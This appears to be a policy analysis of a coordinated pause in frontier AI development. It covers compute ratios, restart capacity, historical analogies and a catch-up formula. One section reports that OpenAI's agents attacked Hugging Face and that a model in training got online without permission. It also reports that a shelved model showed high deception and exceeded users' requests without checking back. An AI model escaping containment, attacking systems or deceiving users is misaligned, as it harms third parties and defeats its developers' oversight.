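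Chinese models are only months behind even though Chinese developers have less compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a partial explanation: export controls affect an individual training run less than a whole ecosystem. A Chinese developer can gather enough chips for one good model and still be short of chips for experiments and customers. Copying also helps. Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but probably doesn't close it. Larger labs can also copy good ideas from smaller ones, especially if the smaller ones publish their models.

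The square root also gives a rough idea of how much pacing would slow research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move compute out of capability research and let auditors check the result. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. With an exponent of 0.5, its research would still run at a little over half the old speed. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year.

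### Forethought's argument and three objections

Parrack argues that the United States can pace AI development without falling behind China because its real advantage is "its multiyear lead on compute", not its few months' lead in research and development. China could copy or steal much of the research lead, but it has no comparable shortcut to millions of chips. The United States could give up some of its research lead to work on safety and security, then use its extra compute to match Chinese research or stay ahead of it, and still have plenty left for deployment.

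Parrack also thinks pacing might not slow American companies much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks, and the extra time could help companies protect their models from spies.

The length of a "multiyear" lead depends on how fast the compute stock grows. If a country's stock doubles every year, a ninefold lead equals a little over three years of growth. The follower would need longer to catch up if the leader kept buying and the follower's stock grew more slowly.

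Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies, as commercial rivals, could not. Parrack argues that if China put half its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match that with a small fraction of its own chips, which would partly answer the objection. This is doubtful if the Chinese half went into a single project, because half of China's stock at the end of 2025 was about 930,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI's entire stock. The United States as a whole could easily match a pooled Chinese project, but it might need to pool some chips itself, and the government and the companies would have to agree on that in advance.

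Another objection is that export controls could fail while the United States is slowing down. This is the most serious of the three because the whole argument depends on the size of the compute lead. Rhodium Group's scenarios compare the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If the American government lets Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers, the ratio falls from a peak of seven in 2027 to between three and five in 2030. With strict enforcement, it reaches 12 in 2027 and is between five and 17 in 2030. Where the ratio falls within each 2030 range depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

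If the ratio fell from nine to three, the United States would keep a useful advantage in deployed copies but very little in research speed. If the ratio between individual labs fell by the same proportion, from 3.5 to about 1.2, the American lab would be only 8 percent faster. A decision to license exports of Nvidia's proposed B30A chip could alone have a large effect. Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) explains that the chip would offer half the performance of Nvidia's B300 at half the price, so a buyer with enough money could get the same total compute by ordering twice as many.

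It is disputed whether tighter controls would preserve the lead. Rhodium Group says Anthropic and its allies believe that the United States can pace itself only if controls slow China at the same time. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others reply that tighter controls would speed up China's effort to make its own chips. Chinese chipmaking still has far to go. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap but still faced major bottlenecks. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project expects SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028. Leaks in the controls therefore look like a bigger threat than Chinese factories during a two-year pause, though the factories could matter more if the pause lasted five years or longer.

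The remaining objection is that the United States might slow down too much and lose the model lead by accident. If it really could do research 1.9 times as fast on demand, it could recover. A lab six months behind would gain about 0.9 months on its rival in each month of work and catch up in a little under seven months, not counting any delay in restarting. But Parrack's figure applies to labs "at equal capability". A rival that had pulled ahead would have better AI researchers, and if they made its own research 1.9 times as fast, the American advantage would disappear. The compute lead therefore protects well against a small mistake, but much less well against a large one that nobody notices in time.

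Lifland raises a different problem. He thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks from AI very small, and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". On that view, even three years of compute lead would not be enough. Parrack's case is for pacing, not for a halt. Extra chips still help a company that runs research below full speed, but if all capability research halts, they don't speed up the participants' research until the halt ends.

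### How the lead changes during a pause

In the worked case, the participants pause for 24 months but keep installing chips. How their compute lead changes depends on whether they actually do. Invented numbers can show how purchases and the ageing of chips affect the ratio of the participants' compute to the holdout's. Suppose the participants start with 90 units and the holdout with 10. At full speed the participants add 90 units a year, which would be in line with the estimate that American production in 2026 nearly equals all earlier sales. The holdout adds five units a year.

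| Participants' purchases | Ratio after 24 months, if no chips wear out | Ratio if each side retires 10 percent of its stock a year |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at 90 units a year | 13.5 to 1 | 13.9 to 1 |
| Capped at 30 units a year | 7.5 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Stop | 4.5 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 |

If the participants keep buying chips, their compute lead grows by half during the pause, even as the holdout narrows the gap between its models and theirs. If purchases are capped, the lead can shrink even while the participants buy six times as many chips as the holdout. If they stop buying, their lead halves in two years, although they keep all the chips they have. They would still have over four times the holdout's compute at the end of the pause.

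Ageing does the most harm to a side that has stopped buying chips, because it no longer replaces the chips it loses and its stock shrinks. That side also misses an improvement that the ratio doesn't capture. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a participant with full data centres could, if it were still able to buy chips, replace old ones and raise its computing power without any new power supply.

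The table assumes that the holdout's purchases don't depend on what the participants do, but they might. If American developers stopped ordering, Nvidia and its suppliers would have chips to sell and a strong reason to look for other customers. If a tenth of the 90 units a year that the participants no longer bought went to the holdout, it would add 14 units a year instead of five. After two years it would have 38 units, and the participants' lead would fall to 2.4 to one, assuming no chips wore out. A purchasing freeze would therefore need stricter export controls than a pause in which the participants kept buying.

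## How quickly could developers restart after a pause?

Chips that a developer buys during a pause will speed up its research only if it also has the people, software, ideas and permission to use them. Some of these affect how soon training restarts, and others affect how fast research progresses afterwards.

A hypothetical example shows why the time a developer takes to restart and its speed afterward need separate estimates. Developer A restarts one month after the pause ends, but so many of its researchers have left that it works at 60 percent of its old speed. Developer B takes six months to restart, then works at 1.5 times its old speed because it has many more chips. Six months after the pause, A has made three months' worth of progress at the old rate and B has made none. B catches up a little after nine months, and by 12 months it has made nine months' worth of progress to A's 6.6.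 A government would prefer A if it expected a crisis within weeks, and B if it cared about its position a year later.

The delay also depends on which preparations can overlap. Suppose a developer needs two weeks to free its chips, three months to get legal approval and four months to rebuild its team. It can restart after four months if it does all three at once, but after seven if nobody will take a job there until the approval comes through.

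### What a restart needs

| Part | What preserves it | What wears it away | Mostly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered chips | Inference and safety work that keep them running; contracts that let the developer take them back | Long-term promises to customers; sites suited only to inference; failed chips that nobody replaces | Delay and pace |
| Teams | Safety research, small experiments where the terms allow them, pay that rewards staying | Departures, lack of practice | Delay and pace |
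| Training code and data | Regular test runs, updates for new chips | Changes in hardware and software; loss of the people who understand the code | Delay |
| Ideas tested only at small scale | Good records, further small experiments | Publication by rivals, disappointing results at large scale | Pace |
| Internal models that help with research | Secure storage, permission to use them | Theft, restrictions on use, better models at the holdout | Pace |
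| Legal authority | A fixed end date or a clear test for restarting | Extensions, lawsuits, new conditions | Delay |

Moving the chips back to training is technically simple, but it means taking capacity away from customers. If a company had raised customers' share of its compute from 19 to 51 percent, as in Larsen and Dean's example, restoring the original split would mean withdrawing more than 60 percent of the compute they were using. The company could reduce this problem by selling some capacity at a discount on condition that it can take it back at short notice, as cloud companies already do. Two years of building for inference may also leave the new chips at sites too scattered for a large pretraining run. They would still be useful for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results, because much of that work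 is inference.

Teams can break up faster than the overall departure rate suggests. If 15 percent of a company's researchers leave each year, 72 percent remain after two years, but a particular group of ten has only about a 4 percent chance of keeping all its members, assuming people leave independently. Few people have managed one of the largest training runs, and much of what they know about keeping one going is not written down. Safety research during a pause would preserve many of the skills needed to restart, since safety researchers also train models and design experiments. Work on new applications would keep engineers employed but give them less practice at training models.

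Code and data are cheap to store, but code written for one generation of chips may run badly on the next. A developer that has bought chips for two years will own at least one new generation. Small test runs, if the pause allows them, would reveal most of these problems early.

The value of untested ideas is harder to judge. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger, so a list of 50 promising ideas might contain only a few good ones. The developer finds out which ones work when it restarts, and each failure at full scale delays it by weeks.

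Internal models may make a restart less dependent on people. In one open-ended AI safety project that IFP describes, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. This was a single problem with two people for comparison, so it is weak evidence about frontier research in general. But IFP also cites an estimate by METR that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Older industries had no way to store skilled labor, but if this estimate is roughly right, a developer that pauses in the 2030s could lose much of its staff and still have stored models able to do most of its research.

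Developers have the least control over their legal authority to resume. A company that paused voluntarily can resume when it chooses, but one paused by a law or a treaty has to wait for the end date or for somebody else's decision. Temporary bans often last longer than planned. The coalition that won the ban is usually still there when it is due to expire, while the industry that opposes it may have less money to spend on lobbying. Even when a ban ends, some of its restrictions tend to survive. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Participants at a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California agreed to let most of the work resume, but under strict safety rules, which the US government relaxed only gradually.

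### OpenAI's interruptions in 2026

OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026 and resumed within weeks both times. The first halt began in late July, after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and lasted two weeks, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). It applied to reinforcement learning for models OpenAI was preparing to deploy. On 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, though smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI didn't answer when asked when the slowdown had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026).

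The second halt followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got online without permission. It lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). This halt went further than the first because OpenAI also stopped all inference on its most capable models, Kahn reported, so its researchers couldn't use them. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents attack its defences and fixed the flaws they found before resuming training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the restart covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of the top models.

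OpenAI changed its training setup when it resumed. Its frontier models now search a stored copy of the web during training, and the company plans to keep them off the live internet until it has better safeguards, Constantin reported.

OpenAI also cancelled a release during the second halt. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Cancelling a release delays revenue and leaves an older model on the market, but it does much less harm to a company's ability to restart, because the company still has the weights, the code and whatever its staff learned from the failure.

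These interruptions are poor evidence about a two-year pause. In 11 days hardly anyone changes jobs, customers' contracts stay in force and no new generation of chips arrives. OpenAI imposed the halts itself and could lift them without anyone's permission. We can therefore learn from their length how long OpenAI took to repair its security, but almost nothing about how long a developer would need to rebuild a team or regain legal permission.

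How work resumed may be more informative. After the first halt, smaller runs resumed while the largest stayed on hold, and after the second, training resumed under a new restriction. A long pause could well end the same way, in stages and with conditions, in which case there would be no single restart date.

### Why a pause might end in a jump

Overhang comes in two kinds. Hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while developers are not using it to train better models. Algorithmic overhang is a stock of better training methods that nobody has yet used at full scale.

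Suppose a company would, in two years of normal development, triple its number of chips and use better methods to triple the effective compute it gets from each one. Its next model would then have nine times the effective training compute of the last one. If the company instead paused for two years, kept buying chips and did no capability research, its first full-size run afterwards would have three times the old effective compute.

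Each tripling of compute tends to bring a roughly similar improvement, so that single run would recover about half the progress the company had missed. If the company also did small experiments during the pause and found half of the missing improvement in methods (a factor of about 1.7), the run would recover about three quarters of it.

This is the argument that a pause leads to a jump in capability. After two years with the same models, users and safety researchers would face a far more capable one within months. Gradual progress over the same period would have given them several intermediate models to study.

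A jump after the pause does not recover all the lost progress, because computing time can't be saved up. If a chip spent two years serving customers, researchers couldn't use that time for experiments, so methods remain behind unless somebody worked on them in the meantime. In the example, the company restarts much faster than it was going before the pause, but it is still behind where it would have been without the pause.

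### Why the rebound might be weak

The argument for a jump assumes that everything a developer needs, apart from research, keeps growing. A pause could stop that growth. If the models on sale no longer improve, customers have less reason to spend more on them, and investors may move their money to other industries. Capital can come back quickly when the pause ends, but researchers who have started other careers take longer to replace, and students who chose another subject during the pause are not available. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve AI chips if their biggest customers were buying fewer.

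The invented chip stocks from the compute section, where the participants begin with 90 units, illustrate how much this matters. The table uses the square-root relation implied by Parrack's figures and sets the participants' research speed before the pause at 1.

| Purchases during a 24-month pause | Chips at restart | Research speed with the team intact | Speed if staff losses cut it by 30 percent |
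|---|---|---|---|
| 90 units a year | 270 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 30 units a year | 150 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| None | 90 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

If developers keep buying chips at the full rate, research resumes at a faster pace than before the pause, even after heavy staff losses. The same losses cancel the benefit of the extra chips when purchases are capped.

Whether companies keep buying chips during a pause probably depends on when they and their investors expect it to end. If everyone believes a pause will end after exactly two years, companies have good reason to buy chips and keep their teams together for the restart. If the pause has no end date, or if investors think governments will extend it, those preparations look like a waste of money. The jump therefore seems more likely after a short pause with a credible end date, and a weak rebound after a long or open-ended one.

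The worked case falls somewhere between the two. The participants still serve customers, so they keep much of their revenue. But once the holdout's models surpass the participants' frozen ones, customers who are free to buy the holdout's models may leave, and revenue could fall just when the participants need money to restart.

### Rebounds in other technologies

Rebounds of this kind are rare in the history of technology. In several hundred charts of costs, performance and records for other technologies, the nearest match is the land speed record. It rose steadily in the 1920s and 1930s, then stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. John Cobb raised it to 394 miles per hour in 1947, but fast progress did not return until 1963. Drivers then raised the record to about 600 miles per hour in a little over two years.

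Jet engines drove the burst of progress in the land speed record. Engineers had developed them for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until airlines began flying jets in the late 1950s. An important input had therefore improved a great deal while the sport stood still, as hardware overhang requires. The comparison is limited, though, because the record didn't quite return to its prewar trend and the burst soon ended. Land speed records also have little economic value, so few people were trying to break them. If the prize had been larger, someone might have put a jet engine in a car much earlier.

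Progress in optical fibre stalled even though research continued, because the next generation of the technology needed three separate advances to work together. It resumed when engineers had all three. On a chart, this looks even more like a rebound, with a steady trend, a flat stretch and then a rapid recovery. Particle accelerators went through similar flat stretches when old designs reached their limits. These cases are evidence about hard technical problems rather than bans.

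The American prohibition of alcohol, from 1920 to 1933, is a closer example of a ban that a government later lifted. Manufacturing improved during those years and brewers in other countries kept working, so American production could have quickly become more efficient after repeal. Americans drank less just after repeal than before the ban, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. Comparable production costs from before and after would be better evidence, but they are hard to find.

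The lack of examples is a reason to doubt that a pause normally causes a jump, but a fairly weak one, because governments have seldom stopped a technology and then fully allowed it again. Two arms-control agreements are more useful cases, since the participants were rivals who thought they might one day have to restart.

### The naval holiday of 1922 to 1936

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited their navies. They agreed, with a few exceptions, to build no new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended this ban to the end of 1936 for Britain, the United States and Japan.

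The treaty also limited aircraft carriers, but it left plenty of room to build them. The United States and Japan each turned two unfinished capital ships into large carriers, and all the navies built cruisers. Designers and shipyards kept some of their skills by working on these ships, and the navies learned to use carriers, which later proved more important in the Pacific than battleships.

Much of the industry still declined. Britain began the five Revenge-class battleships just before the First World War, and two of the five British yards that built them, Beardmore at Dalmuir and Palmers at Jarrow, closed in the early 1930s. The Cramp shipyard in Philadelphia closed in 1927. The treaty was only partly to blame, because the market for merchant ships was also poor and the Depression made it worse. By the late 1930s, Britain had lost so much capacity to make armour that it ordered armour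 from Czechoslovakia.

Battleship construction resumed soon after the holiday ended, but it was slow. Britain laid down *King George V* on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. The designers had worked on the ship during the holiday. It took almost four years to enter service, whereas *Revenge* had taken a little over two. *King George V* was larger and more complicated, and the outbreak of war disrupted its construction, so lost capacity explains only part of the difference. The United States did not lay down its first new battleship until October 1937, partly because it was waiting to settle the size of the guns.

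Stored parts could speed up a restart. Heavy gun turrets took so long to make that Britain designed one more battleship, *Vanguard*, around four turrets it had kept since converting two older ships into carriers in the 1920s. Even so, *Vanguard* did not enter service until 1946.

In the naval case, a country could start building on the first permitted day and still build slowly for years, which supports the distinction between delay and pace. The comparison with AI is weakest on equipment. A yard that builds no battleships may have to close, and its cranes and slipways are of little use for anything but ships. An AI developer can rent out its chips during a pause and earn enough to keep them running. The navies' move into carriers may have a closer parallel in AI. If a pause blocks only the largest training runs, researchers will probably put more effort into small models, better tools for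 AI agents and ways to get more from existing models. When the pause ends, some of that work may matter more than another large run.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted 34 months, not much longer than the pause in the worked case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no formal treaty or inspections. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but it did not.

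The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961. The physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he had objected when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told weapons scientists in July that tests would resume in the autumn. By early November the Soviet Union had carried out more than 50 tests, more than in the whole of 1958, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Weapons designers had spent much of the moratorium on new designs that they could not test, so they had many ready to try once they got permission.

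The United States resumed underground nuclear testing much faster than atmospheric testing. President Kennedy ordered a return to underground testing on 5 September 1961, and the first test took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests began only on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series started. They required ships, aircraft and instruments in the Pacific, as well as Britain's agreement to use Christmas Island. Kennedy was also reluctant to resume them for political reasons, so the time needed to prepare explains only part of the delay.

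In a televised address in March 1962, Kennedy blamed the moratorium for much of the problem. He argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. It would also be hard to keep AI researchers on standby during a pause, because they would probably have many other job offers. By Kennedy's reasoning, a government that can direct its scientists' careers would find it easier to stay ready, though Soviet designers seem to have stayed prepared mainly because they had real work to do.

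Both sides tested at a very high rate once they restarted. The United States carried out more than 90 tests in 1962, its highest total for any year. This is a clearer rebound than the one in the land speed record, but it is a rebound in activity, which doesn't measure how much the weapons improved. Both governments also had further reasons to hurry, because they were rivals and a treaty might soon ban atmospheric tests.

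When the United States ratified the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, it promised to maintain the ability to resume them, and for years it kept aircraft and facilities at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific for that purpose. After it stopped underground tests in 1992, it set targets for how soon it could resume those too. By the late 2010s, official estimates were six to ten months for a simple test, two to three years for one with full instruments and about five years for a test to develop a new capability. Estimates for AI developers would also need to vary by task. Restarting an old training script might take days, while training a model clearly better than the best ones from before the pause would take much longer.

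The moratorium is an imperfect guide to AI because it stopped explosions but allowed design work to continue. It was closer to a pause that blocks large training runs but allows smaller experiments than to the worked case, which halts all capability research. Participants in the worked case would have fewer new ideas to test when the pause ended. But they would not need to send an expedition to the Pacific, because their data centres would already have power, staff and working chips.

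### Restarting after 24 months

In the worked case, the participants would need, at a rough estimate, one to six months after the pause ended to begin a full-size training run. One month is plausible if the end date is firm, safety research has kept the team together and the developer has tested its code on the new chips. Six months is more likely if the developer has to recruit, take compute back from customers and satisfy new safety rules. This range is a judgement based on the components of resumption capacity, since no developer has yet restarted after a pause of that length.

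After training starts, developers still have to complete it, test the model and make repairs. If this takes another two to six months, the first clearly better model arrives three to 12 months after the pause ends. The participants' best models would then have gone 27 to 36 months without a clear improvement, although the agreement lasted only 24.

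## How long would a holdout need to match developers who have stopped?

Suppose the participants stop training today and the holdout is six months behind. The holdout will need more than six months to catch up, even though it has been improving as fast as they have. Some of its speed comes from copying them, and once they stop, it will have less and less left to copy. If its own research is about as fast as you would expect from its chips, it needs roughly eight to ten months. Gan uses 12 months, which assumes a holdout that is weaker at research than that.

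### Own research and diffusion

In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds the same amount of capability every month, while diffusion from a leader that has stopped adds less as the gap shrinks.

A holdout would probably catch up more slowly as it neared the level of the developers who had stopped, because it would have less left to copy. When a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, the useful outputs are the ones its own model could not have produced, and a model that is only slightly stronger produces few of those. The holdout would also run out of methods to copy, since a company that has stopped capability research has no new ones to publish, leak or lose when a rival hires its staff.

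tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities in a similar way. They call some homegrown, meaning that they come from domestic chips, talent and data. The others derive from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return to China, help from American models, and purchases of reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring). This is a sensible list for deciding what to block, but it doesn't match Gan's division. A smuggled chip comes from the leader's side, yet it works just as well after the holdout has caught up. For an estimate of catch-up time, it counts towards own research.

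| What the holdout gets from the leader | Likely effect after the leader halts |
|---|---|
| Model outputs to train on | Worth less as the holdout's models approach the leader's |
| Published or leaked methods | Continue to help until the holdout has worked through the backlog |
| Researchers | May increase, if people leave paused companies to work at the frontier; they bring old secrets only once but go on doing research |
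| Help from the leader's models with coding and experiments | Continues while those models are on sale and better than the holdout's |
| Stolen weights | Close the gap almost at once |
| Smuggled chips and purchased training tasks | Continue to speed up the holdout's own research |

Theft of the weights fits a model of gradual diffusion worst. The forum post *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* argues that if very powerful AI arrives soon, American companies will not have good enough security, and China will probably steal their models and algorithmic secrets. The two sides would then be roughly equal, whatever Chinese developers had achieved by themselves. In that case, catch-up time is the time needed to copy the files and get them running on different chips. A pause would give companies more time to improve their security, but their best model would stay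 the same throughout, so a thief would need to succeed only once and the stolen copy would not go out of date.

Copying might also continue at full speed for a while and then stop, instead of fading gradually. Epoch AI gives two examples of how long it takes to reproduce a breakthrough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Suppose every new idea takes six months to copy. When the leader stops, the follower still has six months' worth of ideas to copy at its usual pace, so it would catch up in six months, as in the naive guess.

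### How much of Chinese progress is copied?

Nobody has measured the share. Most of the existing evidence is about distillation, and it shows that distillation takes few resources and is effective up to a point. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used outputs from its reasoning model R1 to train several much smaller models. According to Epoch AI, the largest of these scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. The smallest scored 28.9 percent. About four billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

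Epoch AI also gives reasons to be cautious about such results. Distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere, particularly on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge. Leading companies can keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Even a lab that understood a rival's new method the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

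There is a good case that distillation matters even less than this. Developers use another model's outputs mainly to give their own model a basic grasp of a task before reinforcement learning begins. Much of the improvement in reasoning comes then, from the model's own attempts. The hard parts of reinforcement learning are inventing varied tasks, writing checks that the model can't cheat and keeping a large training system stable, and a developer can't get these from a rival's chatbot.

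Developers can also do without the head start from distillation. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. This worked, though it took more effort and the model's reasoning was messier. Chinese developers could also pay Chinese mathematicians, doctors and engineers to write out solutions, as American developers pay their own experts. They use model outputs because these are much cheaper and faster to collect.

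Chinese commentary also treats copying as important. TMTPost's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?", December 2026) attributes the earlier catch-up to good engineering and distillation. It warns that the distillation route is narrowing and argues that China needs a self-sufficient research system. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which smuggled chips and stolen technology keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Those figures are larger than any measured lag and combine the effects of chips and ideas, so they are of little use for estimating the share of progress that would fade.

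Both positions on distillation can be partly right, because a Chinese developer may save a great deal of compute by distilling American models and still be able to make steady progress without them. If so, blocking distillation would slow the holdout without stopping it.

### The catch-up formula

Gan turns the two sources of progress into a formula. Let a be the follower's own pace, d the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and G the gap on the day the leader stops. The gap then closes at a speed of

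a + d × (remaining gap).

The term a stays the same while the rest shrinks. To find when the gap reaches zero, it helps to add the constant a/d to the gap. The speed above is exactly d times this sum, so the sum decays at a steady percentage rate, like a radioactive substance. After t months,

remaining gap + a/d = (G + a/d) × e^(−d × t).

On the day the follower catches up, the remaining gap is zero and only a/d is left on the left-hand side. Dividing both sides by a/d and taking logarithms gives

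catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d × G / a.

The number u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research on the day of the halt. If u is 2, the follower was gaining twice as much from copying as from its own research.

In the worked case, let one unit of capability be the progress the leader used to make in a month, so its former pace is 1 and the gap is 6. The follower was keeping up, so its own research and diffusion together also added 1 unit a month. If u is 3.9, its own research supplied about 0.20 of this and diffusion 0.80. Diffusion was therefore closing about 13 percent of the gap each month. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4.9, which is 1.59, by 0.133 gives 12 months for the follower to catch up.

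| Months since the halt | Remaining gap | Gain per month from own research | Gain per month from diffusion | Total gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The follower closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs another eight for the rest. The total time depends heavily on the assumed rate of diffusion. It would have been six months if diffusion had continued at its original rate, and about 29 months if diffusion had stopped completely on the first day.

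The catch-up time of about 12 months is an input to Gan's calculation, not a finding. Gan took it and a lag of four to eight months from the AI Futures Project's judgements, then worked backwards to find how much of the follower's progress must have come from diffusion. The share is 94 percent with a four-month lag, 80 percent with a six-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. Gan says these shares are implied by the model, not measured.

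An earlier period when the frontier was nearly stationary offers a rough check on the 12-month example above. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, finds that the best models did not improve much on GPT-4 for a long time, mostly because OpenAI was trying to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster instead of smarter. On the firm's composite score, Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B reached 86 in July 2024. In December DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Open models had closed about 85 percent of the gap with GPT-4o in five months, whereas the follower in the 12-month example needs eight and a half months to close the same proportion.

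This is only a weak reason to doubt that the last stretch is as slow as the formula implies. Llama and DeepSeek V3 came from different companies, and Meta had plenty of chips. A composite score may also understate the differences between the best models near its maximum. OpenAI had also moved on by December, having released its first reasoning models in September.

### Estimating the holdout's own pace from its chips

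One can also calculate the catch-up time from the holdout's compute rather than assume it. Parrack's figures imply that research speed scales with the square root of compute, so a holdout with a ninth of the leader's compute does research a third as fast. If it was keeping pace with the leader before the halt, diffusion must have supplied the other two thirds of its progress. So u is 2, diffusion closes a ninth of the six-unit gap each month, and the catch-up time is 9 × ln 3, or 9.9 months.

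The table repeats this calculation for other compute ratios and lags, on the assumption that the holdout was keeping pace before the halt and that its own research does not speed up afterward.

| Lag at the halt | Catch-up time if the compute ratio is 2 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.7 months | 5.4 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| 6 months | 7.1 months | 8.1 | 9.9 | 12.0 |
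| 9 months | 10.6 months | 12.1 | 14.8 | 18.0 |

Catching up in 12 months from a six-month lag thus requires a compute ratio of about 24 to 1, far above Parrack's estimates of 9 to 1 between the countries and 3.5 to 1 between their leading labs. Catching up from a four-month lag in the same time would require an implausibly high ratio of about 280 to 1. An eight-month lag would require a little under 6 to 1, which is quite plausible. So if the AI Futures Project is right about the 12 months, the top of its range for the lag fits the chip data much better than the bottom.

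Gan's full calibration has the same problem in a stronger form. It lets research speed up as chips accumulate and models improve, and it makes the follower's own research only as productive as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, a ratio of almost 60 to 1. At the same level of capability, this standard follower does research 13 percent as fast as the leader. Gan also tested stronger followers, and one at 27 percent catches up in 9.1 months and one at 42 percent in 7.6 months. Parrack's two compute ratios correspond to research speeds of 33 and 53 percent, so even Gan's model suggests seven to nine months with these ratios.

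It isn't obvious which ratio to use. Before the halt, the leading American labs set the pace of frontier progress, and none of them had all of the country's chips. This favours a ratio of 3.5 to one and a catch-up time of about eight months. But those labs copied one another, so more compute contributed to frontier progress than any single lab owned. Eight to ten months seems reasonable for the worked case.

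Several things could move the answer outside that range. The holdout might be worse at original research than we would expect from its chips. Epoch AI thinks the labs with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, partly because junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. A team that has spent years reproducing other people's methods may also need time to learn to find its own.

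Research is easier for a lab that is behind than for the leader. Once one lab has shown that something can be done, others know that it is worth the effort, even if they know nothing about the method. Epoch AI compares this effect to the four-minute mile. A holdout could use this advantage until it caught up with the developers who had stopped, and the level it had to reach would stay fixed for two years.

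The holdout's research would probably also speed up during the pause as it added chips. If its pace doubled over a year, the holdout would close a six-month lag in about seven months at 3.5 to one, eight at nine to one and ten at 24 to one.

Pooling chips would have a similar effect. In the scenario AI Futures Project defends in its essay on why America wins, China has 15 percent of the world's advanced chips and puts two thirds of them, or 10 percent of the world total, into one national project. The leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, at most twice as much. A holdout with as much compute as the Chinese project would rely little on diffusion and catch up in about seven months.

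Real catch-up is also less smooth than a curve. A holdout whose research is good enough in month 9 may still have to finish a training run that lasts until month 12. To an outside observer, the holdout would appear to make no progress for several months and then catch up in one day.

In every cell of the table, the holdout reaches the frozen frontier well before a 24-month pause ends. The pause would end first only if the holdout lost almost all diffusion as soon as the participants stopped and was also weak at research. With a six-month lag and no diffusion, the holdout would take 11 months to catch up at a ratio of 3.5 to one, 18 months at nine to one and 29 months at 24 to one.

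### Can the participants lengthen the catch-up time?

Participants could try to slow the holdout by denying it chips or by making their own work harder to copy. In the simple version of Gan's model, with a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either diffusion or the holdout's own research by 10 percent lengthens the catch-up by about 0.6 months.

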